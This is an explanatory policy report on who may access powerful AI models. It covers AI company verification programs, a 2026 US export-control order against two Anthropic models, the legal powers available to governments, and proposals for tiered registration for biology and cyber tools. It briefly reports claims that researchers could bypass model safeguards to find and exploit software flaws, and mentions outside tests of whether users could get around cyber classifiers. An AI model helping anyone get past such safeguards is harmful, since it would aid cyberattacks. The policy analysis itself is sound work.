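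An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains why an organization might not qualify. Anthropic considers the applicant's main business, the laws where it operates, and the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to share. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about where a capability might end up are reasonable, but they also mean that a private company may turn away a lawful business because of its customers.

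Anthropic's equivalent for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more scientists. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't relax the biology safeguards. This separation makes sense because experience testing computer networks isn't evidence of a legitimate need to work on viruses.

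### How company access compares with a state license

The table compares the select agent program with the three programs that have the most detailed public terms. The biology column combines GPT-Rosalind with OpenAI's program for its general models.

| Feature | OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI biology programs | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | US select agent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | ID and security key for individuals; a separate process for organizations | ID check for the person applying | ID for individuals; business verification for organizations | Fingerprints and an FBI records check for everyone with access |
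| Institution | Review of its security work and capabilities | Review of governance, insider controls and security | Statement of security controls; more evidence in higher tiers | Written plans, checked by inspectors |
| Purpose | Authorized defensive work | Approved research by its own staff | Security work that fits the tier | Named agents, activities and location |
| Monitoring | Some safeguards can still block requests | Stricter for Discovery than for Research | Data retention and human review of flagged use, with exemptions | Inspections at least every three years |
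| Appeal | Another attempt, if offered | Instructions in the decision notice | New application after seven days | Formal appeal within 180 days |
| Revocation | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion, under the general-model terms | At Anthropic's discretion | Suspension or revocation under federal rules |
| Outside audit of the program | No mention | No mention | No mention; the government joins Specialized reviews | GAO and an inspector general have reviewed it |

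AI companies can monitor customers continuously, which is their biggest advantage over a licensing agency. A select agent inspector may visit a laboratory once in three years and has to reconstruct what happened from records. Anthropic can examine use as it happens, compare it with the tier the customer applied for, and narrow or withdraw access without waiting for a renewal date.

Customers have good reasons to limit this monitoring, since their requests may include trade secrets or details of unfixed security flaws. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. By default, the customer would also carry out any human review. This protects confidential work, but an organization could end up reviewing evidence of its own misconduct. Automated detection may reduce the problem, though someone still has to interpret the warnings.

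Refused applicants have fewer rights than they would under a state licensing scheme. OpenAI's support staff can't override a Daybreak verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, so an applicant rejected because of an error may have no way to identify it. Anthropic's seven-day wait before reapplying is short, and its page explains what better evidence would look like, but the same company reviews the new application. Although keeping some details of the checks secret makes it harder for dishonest applicants to adjust their story, a separate reviewer could look at the evidence without revealing those details.

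States can also enforce their licenses with criminal penalties, whereas companies enforce their rules through contracts. Ordinary criminal law still applies to someone who uses a model to break into a computer system, but the companies themselves can mainly withdraw access and make financial claims.

The companies also lack a common register. A person whom the federal government bars from select agents can't get around the decision by moving to another university, because the same program would consider the new application. The published terms from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention any shared record of refusals or withdrawals, so someone who is refused access by one company, or loses it, could apply to the other without the second company knowing. Shared exclusion lists, like those Feldman and colleagues proposed for biological tools, would help, but they could also spread one company's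 mistake across the industry unless the people listed had a way to correct it.

### What the companies don't publish

OpenAI's and Anthropic's program pages don't include approval or refusal rates, the number of users who have lost access for misuse, or how often a company rejected someone with a legitimate need. The select agent program, by contrast, publishes its approvals and refusals every year, which gives outsiders some idea of the burden on applicants and the types of problems found in the checks.

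A single refusal rate would be hard to interpret, as it is for select agents. Separate figures for failed identity checks, weak evidence of legitimacy, and security problems would be much more useful. A count of people who failed at first but succeeded after correcting an error would also be useful, since they are likely to include many honest applicants.

Outsiders would learn more from realistic tests like those GAO and the MIT team ran. The companies' program pages report no comparable test of how reviewers respond to false applicants. Anthropic commissioned outside testing of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, which can show whether an ordinary user could get around the classifiers but not whether the company gives reduced safeguards to the right people.

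## What power do governments have over who may use a model?

AI companies write the rules for who may use their restricted models, but in June 2026 the US government overrode those rules by cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. No US statute sets up licenses for AI models or their users, so officials relied on export controls and the companies' cooperation, and the main legal questions remain unresolved.

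### What the US government did in 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

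Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text rules that out, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

This disclaimer limits only what that one section authorizes, and the order preserves every power agencies already have by law. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

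Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

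Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Ordinary identity checks might not have been enough, because a driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

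On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, ending a license requirement that had lasted 18 days. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said that Fable would be available worldwide the next day, DW reported.

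OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) covers both events.

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

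Six companies in a separate White House accord agreed on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern how companies supervise their models. They don't restrict who may use the models.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

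The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the president now controls which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, all without authority from Congress. The June 12 letter showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so later requests carried an implied threat. The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The think tank gives the hypothetical example of an administration that approves one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other.

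The administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation on security. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), emphasizes stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The White House also denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

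The June 12 letter was plainly a licensing requirement, although it covered only one company and only foreign users. The GPT-5.6 case is less clear because OpenAI agreed to a request and publicly called the limited launch a short-term step toward broader availability. But OpenAI agreed just after the government had forced a rival's models offline, so it had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

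Critics accept that the government may sometimes need to act, but object mainly to the process. The Center for American Progress says the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). A laboratory seeking a select agent certificate can read the criteria, apply and appeal a refusal. A company under the unpublished framework may know the criteria, but its competitors' customers and the public do not.

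### What existing laws allow

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews the laws that a president could use without going to Congress. It concludes that each law covers part of the problem, but that no combination of them could support a complete system for licensing AI.

**Export controls** have had the greatest effect so far. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad, or for sharing technology with foreigners in the United States. The June letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and on rules against diversion to foreign military intelligence.

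Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend as far as the letter did. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no code or technology. Someone who questions Claude receives answers but not the model. The military intelligence rules also target specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied to foreigners from any country.

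Export controls are also a poor way to single out dangerous users, because they distinguish foreigners from Americans. They can block a Canadian vaccine researcher but not an American who intends harm. And they generally don't apply to software that its developer has published without restrictions, so they probably don't cover most open-weight models.

**Emergency economic powers** let the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. They come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which could support restrictions on particular foreign customers but doesn't permit general control of domestic users. The law also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and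 an AI company could argue that it also covers a model's answers.

**The Defense Production Act** lets the US government collect information from industry and direct some production for national defense. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. Critics objected that the law is about producing things, not restricting them. The Institute for Law & AI considers that objection weak, but says that using the law to give scarce chips only to approved companies would be unprecedentedly aggressive. These powers provide no obvious way to check individual users. The law's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so using them now depends on a later extension.

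**Funding conditions** could work for AI much as they do for synthetic DNA. An agency could require researchers on federal grants to use certain biological models only through a host that verifies its users. As with synthetic DNA, these conditions would not cover privately funded users.

The Institute for Law & AI puts the select agent statute among the less promising options for regulating biological AI models. The health secretary decides whether to list an agent by considering how exposure to it affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments exist. None of these criteria makes sense for software, so Congress would have to write new ones.

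### Customer checks for rented computing

Governments can also control AI through the computers that run it. This matters most with people who train their own models or run large open-weight ones, because no model developer sees what they do, but they often rent computing power from a cloud company.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the identities of those who were foreign. It would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers and partly on Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

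It has since changed its approach. An export rule that came into force on November 19, 2026 aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they can't buy, by attaching conditions to the hardware used in data centers abroad. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI.

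The exporter must get evidence that the data center checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Exporters have to do more here than sellers of category 3 radioactive sources do. They must also keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), which gives January 19, 2027, as the deadline for public comments.

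The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the export control agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. The agency now claims that its 2023 chip rules already banned some of these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly skeptical of that claim.

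Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let American cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). In December, congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Those three bills mainly concern what China can buy or make.

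All these measures are about foreign access to computing power. They would do little to identify an American renting a few servers to run an open-weight biology model, and nothing to identify someone running a small model on a home computer.

### Constitutional objections

A company or user challenging an AI license would probably begin with the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts have considered whether that protection covers computer code, mostly in disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the court decided. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use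 it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate what code does.

Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers, which people don't read to learn someone's ideas. A model's answers look more like speech, but it isn't clear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the better basis for challenging access rules, because a court wouldn't have to decide whether a machine can speak.

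Identity checks may also discourage people from asking sensitive questions, since they would have to give their names. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The ruling helps a government defending identity checks, but it was about protecting children from sexual material, and a court might be more protective of adults asking about science.

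If courts treat access to a model as protected speech, secret standards will be hard to defend. The Supreme Court has long required clear limits on officials who license speech, and prompt access to a judge for people who need the license. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials can't use threats to make private companies suppress speech. A challenger could cite that ruling against an informal request like the one OpenAI received, but would need evidence of a threat.

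A due process objection doesn't depend on whether a model's output is speech. Laws must give people fair notice of what they require. The June letter specified what Anthropic had to stop doing, so vagueness is a weaker complaint against it than the lack of published reasons, an ordinary appeal or advance notice to customers. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the government exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

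Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the first of these arguments when it sued on June 23. It alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The controls ended before a judge could decide whether they were legal, and short emergency orders may often escape review this way.

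A different Anthropic case has gone further in court. In February and March 2026 the government labeled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. The government had to submit the record behind those actions, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls that record "slim". The case is about government contracting and punishment of a supplier, so it can't settle whether export controls cover remote use of a model. But it shows the value of judicial review, because a company that receives a secret letter may otherwise never see the reasons for it.

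### What the EU and China check

The EU and China both regulate AI services by law, but they check different things.

| Rules | Who has duties | What they verify | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers and professional users | The model's risks and documentation | Ordinary users' identity and purpose |
| China's real-name rules | Online services and phone companies | Users' identity | Users' need or qualifications |
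| 2024 US cloud proposal | US cloud providers | Foreign customers' identity | Most purposes; domestic customers' identity |
| November 2026 US chip rule | Exporters and data centers | Corporate customers' ownership | Individuals' purposes |

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on providers, the companies that develop a model or put it on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act explicitly allows the European Commission to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that no statute explicitly gives the US government. The act also creates a database of high-risk AI systems, in which some public authorities must register their use, but it doesn't register members of the public.

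A developer may still choose to check its users to meet these duties. The act's voluntary code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. The EU therefore leaves companies to choose the checks, but a regulator can ask whether they are adequate.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires users to give their real identities for phone service and many online services. Rules on AI-generated content, in force since January 2023, also require providers to verify users through a phone number, identity number, business registration code or national digital identity service before letting them publish. A phone number is better evidence of identity in China than in countries where anyone can buy an anonymous SIM card, because Chinese phone companies must check who the buyer is.

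China dropped an explicit real-name requirement from the final version of its 2023 measures on generative AI, but its general real-name rules still apply. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

The Chinese system makes it easier to trace someone after a harmful request. It doesn't check whether a person has a good reason to study a pathogen, and it gives a registered student and a registered virologist the same access. Users also lose much of their anonymity, in a country where the authorities use the same identity rules to police political speech. Real-name registration has no effect on people who download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves.

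## What would a registration system for AI model users look like?

No US law requires people to register before they use an AI model, but researchers have proposed several systems that would. Most of these would leave everyday tools open and check only people who want the riskiest tools, answers or training data. The most detailed plans concern biology, and they give much of the checking to universities and other research institutions. Their supporters still can't say precisely which tools are dangerous enough to need these checks.

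### What would trigger registration

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply because developers know how much they used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 AI order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ calculations. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, shows that this threshold was a poor measure of danger. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exceeded the threshold at 1.38 × 10²³ calculations. RFdiffusion was far below it at about 2 × 10²⁰, although it can design proteins unlike any in nature, an ability Rivera considers potentially more hazardous than predicting a protein's shape.

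In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into tiers, using computing power only as a rough minimum. They would also rate how well a system does on tests of dangerous abilities, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get easier terms by calling a powerful model educational.

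Under the proposed three-tier system, anyone could use the lowest tier anonymously, for learning. Researchers and businesses in the middle tier would have to register and verify their identities as the models became more capable. Only vetted organizations could use frontier models. This would be a drastic change, because anyone can now use Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and a model that capable would probably fall in the top tier. Someone who wanted its help with a spreadsheet would then have to work for an approved organization or settle for a weaker model.

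A narrower rule would require registration only for certain questions. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions AI models refuse, divides content into three classes. Models should refuse the most dangerous class for everyone, answer questions about dual-use research only for verified scientists with institutional oversight, and always answer harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that the harmless class includes questions that come close to risky topics. Some material on select agents could stay off limits even to verified scientists.

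The argument for verifying users is that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Without information about the user, a model will refuse some legitimate requests and answer some dangerous ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, which should reduce both kinds of error. Most people would never need to register, but the developer would need software that accurately identifies dual-use questions.

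That sorting is much harder for biological design tools, whose outputs are sequences and structures that current software can't reliably evaluate. Carter and Butchello therefore apply the checks to the whole tool. Its risk level depends on how far someone could misuse its abilities, and can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike known ones, or is useful across many organisms. A question-based trigger seems better for general chatbots and a tool-based one for specialized biology models.

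### Who would register

A system could register individual users, their institutions, or the software companies that build products on a model. If it registers only institutions, the host may not know who made a particular request, while registering only individuals leaves out what their employers know about them.

Feldman and colleagues want both institutions and individual researchers to register, with institutions vouching for their researchers. Before accepting an institution's word, a host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that already has oversight, or a good compliance record. The host would ask for less evidence for a small protein model and much more for a tool that could design whole genomes.

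The system would also refuse applicants who appear on any of several government lists, including those of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organizations and companies under export restrictions, or who have been convicted under biological weapons laws. These grounds for refusal are clear, much like the select agent program's restricted categories, and the institution would make the harder judgments.

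Software companies are harder to include in a registration system. A firm may send thousands of customers' requests to a model through one account, so the model's host can see the firm but not its customers. DNA suppliers have the same problem with resellers. Carter and Butchello would use license terms to limit the spread of downloaded tools. Users could share a level 2 tool only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and could not share level 3 or 4 tools at all.

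In cybersecurity, the main concern may be who most needs the capability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving the fullest access to "keystone defenders", such as makers of major operating systems, because attacks on them can affect many other organizations and they have good security. Other trusted organizations would get partial access, and the standard safeguards would still apply to everyone else. The host would reassess these tiers as models and defenders' needs changed.

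Some proposals would regulate suppliers instead of users. The campaign group ControlAI would require licenses for developers and operators of powerful models, starting with anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That could make the models safer, but operators would still need a way to decide which customers to trust.

### Who would do the checking

Institutions, companies and governments each have information that the others lack.

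| Who checks | What they can see | What they may miss | Their incentives | What a mistake could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institution | Qualifications, projects, conduct at work | Requests to the model | Support its researchers and keep its access | Access for all its staff; reputation |
| AI company or tool host | Requests, outputs, patterns of use | Whether the stated project exists | Gain users and avoid a scandal | Reputation; lawsuits; new regulation |
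| Government agency | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Daily work and model use | Avoid approving an attacker | Political blame; court challenges |

A researcher's institution is probably the best judge of whether her project is real. It hired her, can ask her supervisor about the work, and may already have reviewed the experiment. But it benefits from the grants and publications she brings in, and might not want to report a problem if her colleagues could all lose access as a result.

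The host, by contrast, can notice that a user who claimed to study plant proteins keeps generating something else, but it has only documents as evidence that the plant project exists. It also loses business when it turns customers away. Feldman and colleagues say their scheme would reduce the host's risk by making institutions do the vetting. That should help persuade companies to adopt the scheme, but it could also tempt a host to accept an institution's word too readily.

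For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues suggest that a unit within a federal agency, such as the CDC or the Energy Department, could vet individual researchers and keep a registry of the models that require vetting. Only the government can search intelligence records, and its decision could apply across every company. However, the unit would need dedicated money and staff, and Feldman and colleagues consider this their most difficult option.

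Political control is another drawback. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the US actions of June 2026 moved decisions about who may use AI models from open politics into national security. An agency could refuse a researcher on secret grounds, or favor some fields over others. Toh and Jain would rather have national AI safety institutes certify each system's tier and an international standards body publish the criteria. They consider developers' decisions fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow.

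Cloud companies could also do some of the checking. GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed requiring them to verify their customers. Chan and colleagues still list these companies' inconsistent customer verification as a gap.

An institution that vouches for a user isn't necessarily legally liable for harm the user causes. Under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a careless institution would lose access and standing, but that wouldn't compensate anyone harmed. A contract could require institutions to cover certain claims, as OpenAI's cybersecurity terms do for approved organizations. Without such a contract or a specific law, a victim would probably have to persuade a court that the institution or host had been negligent.

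### What approval would allow

In Carter and Butchello's system, the evidence a user must provide depends on the tool's risk and the kind of access, with lighter checks for hosted use than for downloads.

| Risk level | Example | Who may use it through an API | Who may download all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
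| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, without experimental validation | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to avoid existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | Those who also have a reason to use it |
| 4, high | Uses dangerous pathogens' genomes and new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a reason | Those with a specific project that needs it |

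An "identifiable, legitimate user" needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user also goes through a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and provides evidence of belonging to the scientific community. This evidence could be publications, a conference record, or a job at a company with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the host looks at funding documents and institutional oversight, and may call a colleague who knows the plans.

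When an order matches a pathogen, DNA suppliers often require more than even the strictest of these checks, and may ask for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because a design tool doesn't supply physical material, but they would add oversight if the tool controlled laboratory robots.

### A license that tests competence

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal published online, would require anyone who wants to use an "advanced" system to take an online course on safety and ethics, pass an exam and show valid ID. The process would take roughly five to twelve hours and cost little. One license would cover every advanced system and normally wouldn't expire, although new kinds of models might require more training.

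An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit them. Companies offering advanced systems would have to check that their customers had a license, and could face penalties if they didn't.

The proposal excludes background checks as too slow and expensive for now. This makes it a weak defense against deliberate harm, because a skilled person with bad intentions could pass the exam easily. It would do more to prevent accidents by people who didn't understand a model's limits, and the register of license holders could help investigators after an incident.

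The proposal's rule for which systems require a license also needs work. It would cover systems in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on where people use a system, such as in healthcare or law enforcement. A hospital tool could therefore require a license while a biology model with more dangerous abilities would not.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already combines training with institutional responsibility in All of Us, a research program that links people's genomes to their medical histories. Rivera explains that for the more sensitive data, the researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its users. The researcher takes a course, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. After that, the researcher describes each new project but doesn't have to apply for access again. Rivera calls this a "passport" model. A version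 for AI tools could spare researchers from repeating the same checks with every host, if hosts trusted one another's decisions.

### Controlling the data used to train models

A registration system could also cover the people who build biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. The upper levels would cover data from which a model could learn how viruses infect people, spread or escape immunity.

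Controls would become stricter at each level: logged access at level 1, identity accreditation at level 2, approval of the intended use at level 3 and screening in advance at level 4. The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. They would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use this arrangement for patient records, including through OpenSAFELY in England. If a scientist trained a model on the most hazardous data, she could not take the model's weights out of the environment either.

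There is some evidence that restricting data limits what models can do. When developers left certain viral data out of the training sets for ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Researchers later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and its predictions improved. But this doesn't show that the proposed levels are right. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important, but acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can predict more dangerous traits this way, the levels would need revising.

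### What the system would monitor

Identity checks happen before anyone uses the tool, so most proposals also include monitoring. Feldman and colleagues would watch for mismatches over time and compare each output with known pathogens and harmful functions. If a result looked worrying and didn't fit the user's declared project, the host could freeze it while a person investigated.

A host can pick up some useful signals without reading confidential research. Carter and Butchello suggest looking at the number and pattern of requests, and asking unusually heavy users for more verification. For restricted data, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of someone downloading a large amount in the week before leaving a job. Such a download may have an innocent explanation. The host also needs to know what normal use looks like before it can set a sensible threshold.

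A scientist may use several tools to design one protein, so a single host sees only its own part of the project. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that would follow the design from tool to tool. Each tool would sign its entry with a digital key tied to particular hardware. Each entry would also contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. A shared log that accepts additions but not deletions would make missing records easier to notice.

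A DNA supplier that received such a record could see how the customer arrived at a sequence, which most customers can't prove now. But the signatures show only that nobody altered the record, not that the scientist told the truth about her purpose. Someone also has to read the records for them to be useful.

Berke and colleagues think the technology is mature but the institutions are much less ready. Nobody has been chosen to run the shared system, record-keeping would burden some researchers more than others, and few organizations have staff to review the records. They recommend deciding who will govern the system before spending more on the technology, while groups of DNA suppliers test voluntary submissions.

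### Suspension and appeals

Feldman and colleagues would require human review before a host suspends or revokes anyone's access. This matters because their shared exclusion lists could spread one host's mistake to all the others. Yet they leave review deadlines and appeals to each host, arguing that hosts have different users and resources.

Bloomfield and colleagues would give applicants much firmer rights. They point out that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. Under their plan, researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, so the agency funding the science wouldn't also judge its risks.

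These rights would fit well with shared exclusion lists. A host could freeze an account immediately in an emergency, but before an entry on the list became permanent, a person would have to make the decision, give reasons and allow an outside appeal. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a government decision to restrict a whole model.

### How three applicants would fare

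The table shows how the proposed rules would treat three invented applicants: a vaccine researcher at a university, an independent biologist and a software firm that resells model access. The host in these examples follows Carter and Butchello's levels and accepts institutional vouching.

| Access requested | Vaccine researcher | Independent biologist | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, or level 2 through an API | Passes | Passes | Passes |
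| Level 2 download, or level 3 through an API | Passes with a university email and affiliation | Passes if she belongs to a relevant group; otherwise waits for a sponsor | Waits until it can check its customers |
| Level 3 download | Passes after an ID check and a review of her publications | Waits for the same checks, and probably a sponsor | Refused, because the license forbids sharing |
| Level 4 through an API | Passes after the same checks | Waits for a sponsor | Waits; every customer needs approval |
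| Level 4 download | Waits while the host verifies her project | Refused unless a sponsor supports a specific project | Refused |

The vaccine researcher can register with little trouble because her university has already produced most of the evidence she needs. At level 4 she sends the host her grant and biosafety approval, and the host calls her department. If she wants to train a model on restricted virus data, she needs approval for that use and must work inside a trusted research environment. A delay could be harmful during an epidemic, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

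The independent biologist has the same skills but no employer to vouch for her. She can use the lower-risk tools immediately, and membership in a community laboratory may give her access to a few more. She asks a university to sponsor her access to the rest. The university has to vet her and her project, submit the application and supervise her use. If she misuses the tool, the university's own standing suffers.

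Feldman and colleagues say that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That seems unfair as a general rule. A university gains little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose a lot, so it might refuse an excellent scientist just because its lawyers are cautious. A host should give a refusal much less weight than evidence of misconduct. Carter and Butchello's option of accepting a "reasonable explanation" allows this.

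The reseller may be an honest business with a useful product, but the host learns almost nothing about the customers from the reseller's identity. The reseller could collect its customers' details and pass them to the host, or have each customer register with the host directly. Direct registration is safer because the host can link requests to people and stop one customer without cutting off the others. Neither option helps with downloads at levels 3 and 4, because the license doesn't allow sharing.

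Under the driver's license proposal, the two biologists would take the course and pass the exam, and the software firm would check its customers' licenses. That would be quicker, and fairer to the independent biologist, but the host would not learn whether any of the projects made sense.

### Do we know which tools need these checks?

Rivera's main objection is that managed access for biological design tools has no agreed threat models, which describe who might cause harm with a tool and how. Without them, nobody can say which tools need restrictions, who should run the system or who should have access. Academic laboratories build many of these tools and often can't afford to host them, let alone investigate users. Rivera concludes that managed access isn't the most appropriate control for current tools and would probably obstruct legitimate science more than it would improve security.

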